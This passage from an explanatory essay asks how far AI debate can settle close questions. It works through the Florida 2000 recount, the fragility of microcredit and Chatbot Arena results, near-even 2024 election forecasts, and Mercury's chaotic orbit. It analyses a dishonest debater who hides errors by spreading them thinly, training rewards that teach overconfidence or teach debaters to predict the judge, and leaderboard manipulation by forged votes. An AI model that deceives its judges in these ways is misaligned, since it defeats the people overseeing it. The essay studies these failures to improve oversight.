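A lead of one vote takes as many rounds to settle here as a lead of a million, and the ρ of 10,800 causes no problem because neither debater makes mistakes. (Debaters with perfect knowledge can settle a much wider range of questions than vote counts.) The method assumes that both debaters know every subtotal exactly, down to the single ballot, and that nobody can doubt how a single ballot should count, but neither assumption held in Florida.

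### Estimated subtotals and ambiguous ballots

Suppose that Alice's figure is 600 votes too high, and that Bob can only estimate Bush's statewide lead, with a typical error of 400. He has some reason to doubt her total. Alice then divides the ballots and spreads her error evenly, so that each half is off by 300. If Bob's mistakes on different ballots are independent, his own error does not halve. It falls only by a factor of √2, to about 283. In general, after *k* divisions Alice's error is 600/2*ᵏ* and Bob's is 400/√(2*ᵏ*):

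| Divisions | Ballots in each batch | Alice's error (votes) | Bob's typical error (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | 600 | 400 |
| 1 | 3 million | 300 | 283 |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 150 | 200 |
| 10 | 5,800 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Bob can be fairly confident that the total is wrong and still have almost no idea which half to challenge. If Alice had put all 600 false votes in one small place, they would have become easier for Bob to find as the batches shrank, so a dishonest debater does better by spreading them out.

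Bob might try counting one batch of 5,800 ballots by hand. Over half of the batches are wrong, so he would not need many attempts to find an error. But Alice's error averages less than one vote per batch, so his count would have to be exact. NORC's reviewers disagreed on 8,122 ballots, which is about eight per batch if those were spread evenly. Bob cannot prove a one-vote error in a batch with that many disputed ballots.

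More rounds of debate do not help decide whether a punch card with a dimple beside Gore's name is a vote. The judge and both debaters can see the dimple, but whether it counts depends on a rule, and the ballot has no fixed value until someone chooses one. If Alice leaves out dimples and Bob includes them, each can give subtotals that are correct under their own rule, because they disagree about whether dimples ought to count.

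Keating checked whether people who left incomplete marks for president voted for the same party for the Senate, as most voters do. On valid punch-card votes, 86 percent of Gore's voters and 83 percent of Bush's did so. Where the presidential mark was only a dimple or one loose corner, the figures were 82 and 79 percent. Bob can therefore argue that most dimples are real attempts to vote. Alice can reply that the instructions told voters to push the chad through, and that a standard on which trained reviewers so often disagree will not treat voters equally. Inspecting the card more closely will not settle their disagreement, because Bob cares more about what voters intended and Alice cares more about uniform rules.

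The judge could fix a rule before the debate starts. That would settle whether dimples count, but whoever picks the rule may be picking the winner. The choice is fairer if nobody knows whom it will help, as in 2000, when both campaigns guessed wrong about which rule favored them. Even with a rule that counts every dimple, people would still have to decide whether a faint mark is one.

### How election law ends a close count

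Election officials have to name a winner by a certain date, however close the count is. The Florida Senate's *County canvassing board; duties* (2025) requires a machine recount if the margin is half a percent or less, which is about 30,000 votes in an election the size of the one in 2000. If the margin after that recount is a quarter of a percent or less, officials examine the overvotes and undervotes by hand, unless the losing candidate declines or there are too few such ballots to change the result, according to the Florida Senate's *Manual recounts of overvotes and undervotes* (2025).

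The hand recount now covers overvotes, which both campaigns misjudged in 2000. A ballot counts if it clearly shows a definite choice, and the state must specify in advance which marks show this for each voting system. Counting teams have at least two people, from different parties where possible. They send unclear ballots to the county's canvassing board, which normally consists of the elections supervisor, a judge and the chair of the county commissioners. These rules partly meet the requirements that the US Supreme Court set for a recount in 2000. A passage on FindLaw quotes the Court's demand for "adequate statewide standards for determining what is a legal vote".

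Other rules end the process. If the equipment passes a test before the machine recount, the law presumes the new tally is correct. Counties must report it by 3 p.m. on the ninth day after a general election. A county that has not finished by then resubmits its original figures, even if the recount has already found mistakes. It must still complete the recount. In presidential elections, federal law now also requires each state to certify its electors at least six days before they meet in December.

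Recounts seldom change the winner, but they can correct errors, such as a batch of ballots that someone forgot to scan. The presumption and the deadlines can settle who takes office even when the count is unclear, but they add no information about the votes. A debate judge could have confirmed from Florida's certificate that the state had declared Bush the winner, but not whether he had received more valid votes than Gore.

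Florida and many other states break ties in the official totals by drawing lots. Virginia did so after a 2017 House of Delegates election. A recount put the Democrat, Shelly Simonds, ahead by one vote. The next day, a panel of judges considered a ballot on which the voter had filled in the ovals for both candidates and drawn a line through hers. The judges counted it for the Republican, David Yancey, which tied the count at 11,608 votes each. An official then drew Yancey's name from a bowl, and his party kept its majority in the chamber. The draw decided who got the seat but gave no evidence about whether the judges had read the ballot correctly.

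## Sums of many small effects: microcredit trials and chatbot rankings

Every valid ballot in Florida had the same weight. In many other close questions, a total or an average combines gains and losses of different sizes that nearly cancel. Suppose that a policy affects 1,000 people as follows:

| Effect on each person | People | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 51 | +510 |
| +1 | 455 | +455 |
| −1 | 445 | −445 |
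| −10 | 49 | −490 |
| Total | 1,000 | +30 |

The policy does slightly more good than harm. But if two of the people listed as gaining 10 really lost 10, the total falls by 40, to −10. It also falls to −10 if four of the large gains are left out. It would take 16 wrong signs among the small effects to make the total negative. If every figure is too high by 0.04, the true total is −10.

In the drug example's terms, ρ is about 64, so wrong signs on 1.6 percent of the positive effects can reverse the answer.

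### Finding the observations that matter most

You can easily see which people to leave out of this table, but this is much harder in a real study, where trying every possibility would take too long. With only 400 observations, there are over a billion ways to leave out four, so repeating a one-second analysis for all of them would take more than 33 years.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a shortcut that works for most common statistical methods:

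1. Give every observation a weight of 1. Removing an observation means changing its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the estimate changes as the weight of one observation changes. This rate is the observation's influence, ψ.
3. Rank the observations by influence, starting with those that do most to support the conclusion.
4. Add up the influences from the top of the list. Removing the first *k* observations changes the estimate by roughly −(ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ_k). Stop when this is enough to reverse the conclusion.
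5. Delete those observations and run the original analysis again.

In a trial that compares the average profits of two groups, a treated household's influence is its profit minus the average for treated households, divided by the number of treated households. An untreated household's influence is calculated the same way from the untreated group, but with the opposite sign. A household therefore has a lot of influence if its profit is far from its group's average.

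The first four steps are approximate, but the fifth is exact. If the conclusion reverses when the analyst runs the analysis again, it certainly depended on those few observations. If the method finds no such set, one may still exist, because several observations can matter a great deal together while none stands out alone. (Medical researchers use a simpler count of this kind, the fragility index, for clinical trials.)

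### One household out of 16,561

Microcredit means small loans, usually to poor people who want to start or expand a business. Broderick and her co-authors applied their method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, each in a different country. The trials compared the business profits of households with and without better access to these loans.

In Mexico, households with access to loans made $4.55 less profit per fortnight on average, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The standard error, which measures how far random sampling typically moves an estimate, was $5.88, so the trial did not show that the loans had any effect on profits. The method predicted that removing one of the 16,561 households would raise the estimate by $4.95. When Broderick and colleagues removed it, the estimate rose to +$0.40.

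Assuming about half of the households had access to the loans, that household's fortnightly profit or loss differed from its group's average by about $41,000. Removing that household lowered the standard error from $5.88 to $3.19, so it accounted for about 70 percent of the squared standard error.

The original estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so nobody had good reason to rely on its sign. More surprisingly, removing a few more households can make the result statistically significant, by the usual test, in either direction. The loans appear to raise profits by $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55, when 15 households are removed, and to lower profits by $10.96 when 14 others are removed instead.

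| Trial | Households (approx.) | Estimate ÷ standard error | Removals that reverse the sign | Removals that give a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 16,560 | −0.8 | 1 | 15 |
| India | 6,800 | 1.4 | 6 | 32 |
| Morocco | 5,500 | 1.5 | 11 | 30 |
| Ethiopia | 3,100 | 0.9 | 1 | 66 |
| Bosnia | 1,200 | 1.9 | 14 | 40 |
| Philippines | 1,100 | 0.9 | 9 | 58 |
| Mongolia | 960 | −1.5 | 16 | 38 |

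The largest trial is among the easiest to reverse and the smallest is the hardest, even when measured by the number of households removed rather than their share. Pooling the trials did not solve the problem. Broderick and her co-authors fitted a model of all seven that allows for a few households with extreme profits. They estimated that access to loans significantly raised profits among profitable households, but removing 74 of about 35,000 households, or 0.2 percent, reversed the sign of the estimate.

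### Why a small standard error does not reveal the problem

None of the seven estimates was statistically significant, but significant results can also be reversed by removing a small share of the data. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A study found that, a year later, people who had gained coverage through the lottery were about 10 percentage points more likely to say that their health was not poor. This estimate was 5.5 standard errors above zero, which most researchers would regard as conclusive. Yet removing 155 of about 23,400 respondents reversed its sign, and removing 219 gave a significant result in the opposite direction.

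Broderick and her co-authors explain this with three quantities. The signal, Δ, is how far the estimate would have to move to reverse the conclusion. The noise, σ, measures how much the data vary, and it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The third, which they call the shape, depends mainly on the share of observations removed. A conclusion is fragile if

Δ/σ ≤ shape.

For the most helpful 1 percent of observations, the shape is about 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and never more than 0.1. The sample size *N* doesn't appear in this condition, but the standard error is σ/√*N*, so it shrinks as researchers collect more data. With normally distributed influences, removing that 1 percent can move an estimate by 2.7 standard errors in a sample of 10,000 and by 27 in a sample of a million.

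The 1,000 people in the first table show the same thing. Their average gain is 0.03, which is only 0.3 standard errors above zero. In a sample of 100,000 people with the same proportions, the average gain is still 0.03, but it is 2.9 standard errors above zero and statistically significant. To make the total negative, you would have to leave out 301 of the large gains, which is 0.3 percent of the sample, compared with 0.4 percent in the small sample.

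Some results are much harder to reverse. Progresa, a Mexican government programme, gave money to poor households in randomly chosen villages, and researchers measured how much those households consumed. They also studied households there that were not poor enough to qualify, to see whether the money had helped them indirectly. The table compares the last period of that study with the Oregon and microcredit results. Its third column is Δ/σ, calculated from the published estimates, standard errors and sample sizes.

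| Result | Estimate ÷ standard error | Signal ÷ noise | Share of the sample whose removal reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profit | −0.8 | 0.006 | 0.01% |
| Progresa, households that did not qualify | 2.3 | 0.035 | 0.70% |
| Oregon, health not poor | 5.5 | 0.036 | 0.66% |
| Progresa, poor households | 7.6 | 0.074 | 6.63% |

The Oregon result and the result for households that did not qualify for Progresa have nearly the same ratio of signal to noise, and removing nearly the same share of the data would reverse either one, although the Oregon result is far more secure when judged by standard errors. To reverse the result for the poor households, an analyst would have to remove 697 of about 10,500. That result is robust because the payments raised consumption by a lot relative to how much it varied between households.

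Extreme values are only part of the explanation. The Progresa researchers had already excluded the highest-consuming households from the group that did not qualify, yet the result for this group was still the fragile one. Removing three households made it statistically insignificant.

If data are missing at random, a study won't lose exactly the 1 percent of its sample that most supports the result, and the standard error is a good guide. But people who refuse a survey or cannot be found may differ from those who answer, and a policy usually applies to a different population from the one studied. Broderick and her co-authors therefore recommend treating fragile results as less likely to hold elsewhere, not throwing them out. Whether the Oregon question is on a knife edge depends on which errors the judge is worried about. Random errors are very unlikely to change the answer, but a small group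 of respondents who all misreported their health in the same direction could.

### Which chatbot is best?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to rankings of language models, including the one from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors to the site type a prompt and get answers from two unnamed models (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). They vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learn which models they were comparing only after voting.

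To turn these votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a score θ and assumes that the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Two chatbots with equal scores each win half the time, and a chatbot one point ahead wins 73 percent of the time. A computer finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

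A vote changes the scores more when its result is more surprising. If a strong model should beat a weak one 90 percent of the time, one loss lowers the strong model's score about nine times as much as one win raises it.

Huang and colleagues examined 57,477 votes from the site. The top two models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, and removing two votes, or 0.0035 percent, made them swap places. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked far below it. One voter had asked how to package Python code for others to install, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it preferred the GPT-4 answer each time. Broderick, who also worked on this paper, says in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that the voters may have clicked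 the wrong button or not been paying attention.

The narrow gap between the two versions explains much of this, but not all. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals to change the leader. When they also excluded the next three models, it took 63, still only about 0.1 percent of the votes. On MT-bench, where judges, mostly graduate students, compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it took 92 removals out of 3,355 votes, or about 2.7 percent. Better questions and more careful judges may explain the difference, though MT-bench also covers only six models.

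Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they dropped 0.1 percent, it stayed the same in 97 percent of trials. The site also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if their margins of error overlap. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in that ranking.

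Later work supports the main finding but shows that it applies mostly to close pairs of models. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, analysed the same votes with a similar method and changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. They needed about 13 times as many changes, on average across several datasets, when the new order also had to be clear of the margins of error. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) covers a much larger file of about 1.8 million votes and calculates how many forged votes an ordering is guaranteed to survive. The guarantee covers about 2,000 forged votes for pairs that are far apart and 345 for GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4 Turbo, but the closest pairs have no guarantee.

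The Bradley–Terry formula may be slightly wrong for closely related models such as the two GPT-4 versions. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as the formula predicts, perhaps because people notice the few details that differ between the answers. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

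### What two debaters can cite

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether microcredit raised average profits in the Mexican trial. The judge can look up any household but has no time to read all 16,561 records. Alice cites ten households that had access to loans and made far more than the average household without access. Bob cites ten that had access and made far less. The judge looks up all 20 and finds that Alice and Bob described every record accurately.

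The judge has no total and can learn almost nothing about the average from the two lists, because both would exist whether the average had gone up or down. Alice's examples are accurate, as are Bob's, so he cannot refute any of hers. He would be right to complain that they are unrepresentative, but so are his own.

Debaters who quote evidence can do well on other kinds of question. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters quoted evidence and judges asked them questions, and obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem. A quotation is most useful when one passage can settle the matter, but no single household can show that an average is above zero. (Some theoretical work deals with debates in which the judge sees only a few pieces of evidence.)

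The judge could insist on a random sample instead of letting the debaters choose. This works when the average is far from zero, but not when it is close. For the 1,000 people in the first table, the judge would need to check about 980 of them before the estimated total was two standard errors above zero.

Alice and Bob can also be selective with whole analyses. Alice can remove 15 households from the Mexican data and report a significant rise in profits, and Bob can remove 14 others and report a significant fall. Both have calculated correctly on 99.9 percent of the data. Each will have a reason for the exclusions, for example that a profit of $41,000 in two weeks must be a typing error, or that the household is too unusual to represent ordinary borrowers. The judge now has to decide which records belong in the average. Alice and Bob could settle the arithmetic by halving the list, as with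 the Florida ballots, but the judge still wouldn't know whether an extreme record is a mistake or describes one of the few businesses that the loans transformed.

The data-dropping method can help by showing the judge which records to check. If one household decides the sign, someone can go back to the original questionnaire and see whether the figure is right. But the method searches only for observations that support the current conclusion, so any errors it finds will favor that conclusion. The two votes in the chatbot ranking look like mistakes, but deleting only those two could be unfair to the other GPT-4 version, which may also have lost votes to careless clicks that the method would not look for. To be fair to both versions, the judge would need a rule for identifying mistaken votes and would have to apply it to all 57,477 votes.

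## A near-even forecast: the 2024 US presidential election

The disputes over Florida's ballots and Mexico's household records were about what existing records added up to, but no record can settle a forecast before the event happens. On the morning of 5 November 2024, some of the best-known forecasters of the US presidential election gave Kamala Harris, the Democrat, and Donald Trump, the Republican, almost exactly equal chances of winning.

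The final forecast from 538, then ABC News' forecasting site, gave Harris a 50.33 percent chance of winning, Trump 49.45 percent, and an Electoral College tie 0.22 percent, according to *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election* (Morris, 2024). Harris won 50.015 percent of Nate Silver's 80,000 simulations, according to *Nate Silver's final forecast* (Liu, 2024). Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024) gave her a 53 percent chance and projected 270 electoral votes for her, exactly the number she needed. The other figures in the table come from MNI's *US elections DDHQ leans slightly to Trump in final forecast*.

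| Forecaster | Harris | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| 538 | 50.33% | 49.45% |
| Nate Silver | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Split Ticket | 53% | 47% |
| The Economist | 56% | 43% |
| CNalysis | 69.8% | 29.5% |

Reports differ on The Economist's forecast, probably because the magazine updated its model once more after 4 November. Asia Business Daily's *Until Election Day... Trump vs Harris Final Win Probability 50-50* (2024) gives the model's forecast as 50–50 as of that date. Betting markets, by contrast, put Trump's chances above 60 percent. He won with 312 electoral votes.

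### How a simulation arrives at 50 percent

Voters choose the president state by state, so a forecaster has to turn opinion polls into a probability of reaching 270 electoral votes. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, describe the ingredients: national polls, state polls, and "fundamentals" such as economic growth and the president's approval rating. A typical model then works roughly like this:

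1. Combine the ingredients into an expected lead for one candidate in each state.
2. Draw a random error for the country as a whole and a further error for each state, with similar states tending to err together.
3. Add the errors to the expected leads, see who wins each state, and add up the electoral votes.
4. Repeat this tens of thousands of times. A candidate's probability is the share of the runs that he or she wins.

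The random errors matter so much because the polls were close. In 538's final averages, no candidate led by more than 2.1 points in any of the seven swing states, and Harris led by 0.2 points in Pennsylvania, the state most likely to decide the election. Morris expected the polls to miss by 3.8 points on average, with either candidate equally likely to benefit. If such errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 4.8 points, and a 0.2-point lead gives Harris a 51.7 percent chance of winning Pennsylvania. Each extra point of lead adds about 8 percentage points to that chance, so a shift of about half a point in the polling lead would move a forecast from 52 percent to 48 percent.

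Gelman and his co-authors did a similar calculation for 2020. Lowering Joe Biden's expected share of the vote from 54 to 53.5 percent reduced his chance of winning from about 87.5 to 81.6 percent. Because nobody can measure public opinion to a tenth of a point, they concluded that even when the chance of winning is rounded to a whole percentage, the last digit is meaningless.

Harris won 40,012 of Silver's 80,000 simulations, 12 more than half. The standard error from simulation alone was 0.18 percentage points, so another 80,000 runs could easily have put her below half. About 44 million runs would be enough to show that the model's probability was above 50 percent if it was 50.015 percent, but they would not correct errors in the polls.

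More polls don't help much either when pollsters share a mistake, for example because one party's supporters are less willing to answer. In a discussion under his *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), Gelman explained that The Economist's model, which he helped build, allowed about 2.5 points of uncertainty for the average bias of the national polls even on election day. The actual errors were of similar size. The *Task Force on 2024 Pre Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) from AAPOR, the American professional association for pollsters, finds that late polls overstated Democratic margins by 2.7 points across all offices in 2024, after 4.6 points in 2020 and 3.1 in 2016.

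An even forecast does not mean that the result will be close. When Morris shifted every poll 4 points toward Harris, she won 319 electoral votes, and when he shifted them 4 points toward Trump, Trump won 312, the same number he won in the actual election.

### What Alice and Bob could settle on 4 November

People arguing over a forecast may be asking whether Harris will win, whether her probability of winning is above one half, or whether 52 percent is a better forecast than 48. A debate can achieve different things depending on which of these questions they are asking.

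Suppose Alice says the day before the election that Harris will win, and Bob says that she will lose. They can lay out every poll and economic statistic, and a judge who listens well will end up near 50 percent. If the judge must still answer yes or no, the verdict will be right about half the time however well the debate goes. Debate is supposed to draw out what the debaters know, but neither of them knows who will win, and the vote count will settle the question within a day or two anyway.

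Suppose Alice and Bob now debate whether Harris's probability is above one half. As with the PFAS limits, they could calculate the answer if they agreed on a model and its inputs. Otherwise they have to argue about the inputs. Bob may point out that polls underestimated Trump in 2016 and 2020. He can cite a study, which Gelman mentions, finding that polling errors in a state tend to favor the same party in successive elections. Alice can answer that pollsters have been trying to correct the problem, and that since the 1930s polls have underestimated the two parties about equally often. The Economist's team left the persistence of state polling errors out of its model for a reason much like Alice's, though Gelman conceded that the team might be ignoring useful information.

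Both arguments are reasonable, and the judge has to decide how much weight to give each. On 538's figures, an expected polling bias of just 0.04 points toward Harris would put her chance of winning below one half. No judge can estimate how quickly pollsters learn from their mistakes that precisely. It's also doubtful that an exact probability exists. Two careful people with the same evidence may arrive at 49 and 51 percent, and neither has necessarily made an error. The polls did underestimate Trump a third time, but that alone does not show that Bob was right to expect it.

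Alice and Bob have more to argue about when they compare two published forecasts, because one may contain a mistake they can point to. In September 2020, the model from FiveThirtyEight (later renamed 538) implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30 percent chance of losing the election. California is so Democratic that he could hardly win it without a national landslide. Gelman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model treated the states as too independent of one another. Their own model for The Economist had once given Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote. That seemed too high to them, so they investigated and found bugs in their code. In 2024, a debater could have attacked CNalysis's 69.8 percent for Harris, which, according to MNI, seemed to rely heavily on a single surprising poll of Iowa.

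Debate can therefore weed out bad forecasts before the election, but it is much less useful for choosing between two forecasts that have no obvious fault. Split Ticket itself warned that 47 and 53 percent are not very different in practice, and that models aren't built for such fine distinctions.

### What a score can tell

After the event, people can compare forecasts with a scoring rule, which turns each stated probability and the outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

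The logarithmic rule is an example. A forecaster who gives an event probability *q* scores ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. (Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The unit is the nat.) If the true probability is *p*, the average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. Any other answer lowers the average score.

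Suppose Alice forecasts 0.52, Bob forecasts 0.48, and Alice's probability is correct. Her log score is higher than his by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.080 nats, if the event happens, and lower by the same amount if it doesn't. Her average advantage is 0.52 × 0.080 − 0.48 × 0.080, or 0.0032 nats per question. The gap on any one question is 25 times as large as that average, so it takes many questions to show that her forecasts are better.

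To see how many, let Alice always say ½ + *d* and Bob always say ½ − *d*. Count +1 when the event happens and −1 when it does not. Alice's lead in nats is just a multiple of this count. If she is right, the count rises by 2*d* per question on average, and its standard deviation per question is close to 1. After *n* independent questions, the expected count is 2*dn* and its standard deviation is about √*n*. For Alice to be ahead 95 percent of the time, the expected count has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

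2*dn* = 1.645√*n*, so *n* ≈ 0.68/*d*².

The same number of questions gives Bob a 95 percent chance of being ahead if he is right. Halving the distance from one half quadruples the number of questions needed. The table uses the exact standard deviation, which is slightly below 1.

| Stated probabilities | Average advantage of the right one (nats) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.081 | 65 |
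| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.020 | 270 |
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.0032 | 1,700 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0008 | 6,800 |

Presidential elections happen once every four years, so a set of 1,700 questions, each about a different election, would take 6,800 years to collect. It would take about 270,000 elections to tell 538's forecast of 50.33 percent from Silver's 50.015 percent.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how long a forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. A forecaster who picks the winner 75 percent of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to be ahead with 95 percent probability. At 65 percent it takes 65 elections, and at 55 percent it takes 559. Cutting the forecaster's edge over the coin from 15 points to 5 makes the wait about nine times as long, consistent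 with the inverse-square law.

Forecasts tend to fail in many states at once, so each election provides fewer than fifty independent tests. If the correlation between any two states' errors is *r*, *N* states are worth only *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty states are worth about two, and adding thousands of counties wouldn't raise the number above two. Grimmer and his co-authors simulated a world in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. Even using state results, it took 21 elections, or 84 years, to show that it was better than The Economist's model.

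Gelman objects in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that counting only wins and losses ignores the vote margin. Predicting the 1984 election by coin flip would have been absurd, since the Republican was far ahead, and a forecaster who predicted the size of that landslide deserves credit. He is right about landslides, but margins help less when two forecasts are both near even. If Alice and Bob assume the same normally distributed polling error, their forecasts of 0.52 and 0.48 correspond to expected leads a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Telling the forecasts apart would take about 1,100 elections using margins, compared with 1,700 using only wins and losses. Gelman accepts that there will never be enough data to rank reasonable forecasts by accuracy.

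AI developers can train a system on thousands of questions that have already resolved, rather than wait four years for each election. The 1,700 questions must be independent, though, so a hundred questions about the same election would count as fewer than a hundred. And a long record shows only which forecaster is better on average, not whether 52 percent was the right figure for Harris.

### What one result teaches

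Suppose a judge thinks 0.52 and 0.48 are equally likely to be the right probability of a Harris win, and Harris then loses. A loss had a 52 percent chance if 0.48 was right and a 48 percent chance if 0.52 was right, so the judge should now be 52 percent confident in 0.48. The judge has learned almost nothing about which forecast was better. If a training method gives the whole reward to the debater whose side matched the outcome, it will reward the debater with the worse forecast 48 percent of the time.

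A single result is more informative about a confident forecast than about a near-even one. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists the chances forecasters gave Hillary Clinton on election morning, from 72 percent at FiveThirtyEight to 99 percent at the Princeton Election Consortium. Trump's victory was 28 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, so it is strong evidence against the 99 percent forecast.

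People often read more than this into a result. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* describes a model that gave Harris a 25 percent chance of winning 100 days before the vote. Her defeat favours that model over a coin flip by only 3 to 2, though its makers also cite its record in earlier elections. East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* praises the university's political scientist for predicting that Harris would get 49.1 percent of the two-party vote. She got 49.19 percent. His forecast was the closest from a group of academics, but someone in a large enough group will usually come very close by luck.

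### Why winning more often is the wrong goal

Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem with their debate rules. Suppose an honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98 percent chance of being true, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the debater whose estimate was closer to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 percent of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate their confidence.

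They fixed this by using a proper scoring rule and training the debaters to maximise their expected score instead. The exaggerator scores 0.02 nats more than the honest debater when the claim is true, but 5.3 nats less when it is false. On average, the exaggerator loses about 0.09 nats per question, even though it usually scores higher.

The same thing happens near even odds. If the right answer is 0.52 and a debater says 0.90, he still beats an opponent who says 0.52 on 52 percent of occasions, but under the logarithmic rule he scores an average of 0.47 nats lower. If he says 0.56 instead, he loses only about 0.003 nats on average, because the penalty grows roughly with the square of the exaggeration. Honesty still earns the best average score, but near the truth the incentive is weak, and luck on individual questions easily hides it.

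Scoring a forecast also requires knowing the outcome. If developers cannot wait for the election result during training, they might use the judge's own probability instead. A judge who thinks Harris has a 48 percent chance will then reward the debater who says 48, even if 52 is right, and both debaters will learn to predict the judge's estimate instead of the election result.

### Would better forecasters leave fewer even odds?

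A better forecaster, human or AI, could move many questions away from 50 percent. If current polls showed a tie in each of a series of races, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a forecaster who halved that error would pick the winner five times out of six, by the same normal approximation. Only about one race in eight would still have odds between 40 and 60 percent, and in a typical race the favourite would have a chance of about 88 percent.

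Nobody could say beforehand which candidate the better forecast would favour. Gelman and colleagues point out that changes in a good forecast should be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects the probability to rise should raise it now. So 50 percent can be a good forecast on today's evidence even if somebody with better evidence would say 88 percent.

A forecaster who says 50 percent on every question would soon be noticed. If another forecaster says 80 percent on some of the questions and 20 percent on the rest, fewer than 30 independent questions would be enough to show which of them was right, with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. But if the second forecaster studies a question for weeks and still says 50 percent, both get the same score on it. The extra work may have made the 50 percent better supported, but neither the score nor a yes/no verdict can reflect that.

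The benefit of better forecasting depends on why the odds were even. By the day before the November 2024 election, 83 million people had already voted, so part of the missing information was how they had voted. A better way of finding that out could have moved the forecast far from 50 percent. Some outcomes also depend on details too small for any forecaster to measure, and their odds may stay even however good forecasters become.

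## A chaotic outcome: whether Mercury's orbit stays stable

Details too small to measure will determine whether Mercury is still orbiting the Sun in five billion years, when the Sun is due to swell into a red giant. Newton suspected that the planets' pulls on one another might slowly disrupt their orbits. Astronomers know these forces far better than the EPA knows the effects of PFAS or pollsters know who will answer the phone, but still cannot calculate what will happen to Mercury.

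### 2,501 versions of the solar system

In 2009 Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau of Paris Observatory published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, which included all the planets, the Moon and general relativity. The runs differed only in the size of Mercury's starting orbit, which changed by 0.38 millimetres from one run to the next. The first and last differed by 95 centimetres, less than the uncertainty in astronomers' measurements. Each run took nearly four months, and the whole set took 7 million hours of processor time, according to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from Laskar's institute.

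In about 99 percent of the runs, the orbits kept changing slightly, much as they do now. In the other 1 percent, Mercury's orbit became very elongated. An orbit's eccentricity measures how elongated it is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long, thin ellipse. Mercury's is now about 0.2 and would have to exceed 0.7 for Mercury to hit Venus, according to *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012). It passed 0.7 in 23 of the 2,501 runs.

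Jupiter's pull is the main reason Mercury's orbit could become unstable. Mercury's elliptical orbit turns slowly around the Sun, completing a full turn in about 232,000 years, while Jupiter's takes about 305,000. If the two ever turn at the same rate, Jupiter's pull keeps acting in the same direction and stretches Mercury's orbit. General relativity makes Mercury's orbit turn slightly faster, which keeps the rates apart. When Laskar left relativity out, the chance of a collision within five billion years rose from about 1 percent to 60 percent.

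In one of the 2,501 runs, Mars's orbit became elongated too, and after about 3.4 billion years all four inner planets were on unstable paths. Laskar and Gastineau computed 201 slightly different continuations from around that time. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus did in 18, and Mercury did in one. Mars left the solar system in five.

### How fast a small error grows

In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different later states. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The Lyapunov time, τ, measures how quickly the states move apart: it is the time in which a small difference grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72. After a time *t*, a starting difference δ₀ has become

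δ(*t*) = δ₀ *e*^(*t*/τ),

until it is as large as the orbits themselves and cannot grow further.

For the inner planets, τ is about 5 million years. The distance from the Earth to the Sun is about 4 × 10¹⁴ times 0.38 millimetres, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 33.6. An error of 0.38 millimetres therefore grows to the Earth–Sun distance in 33.6 × 5 million years, or about 170 million. (Laskar's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase every 10 million years, gives about 150 million.)

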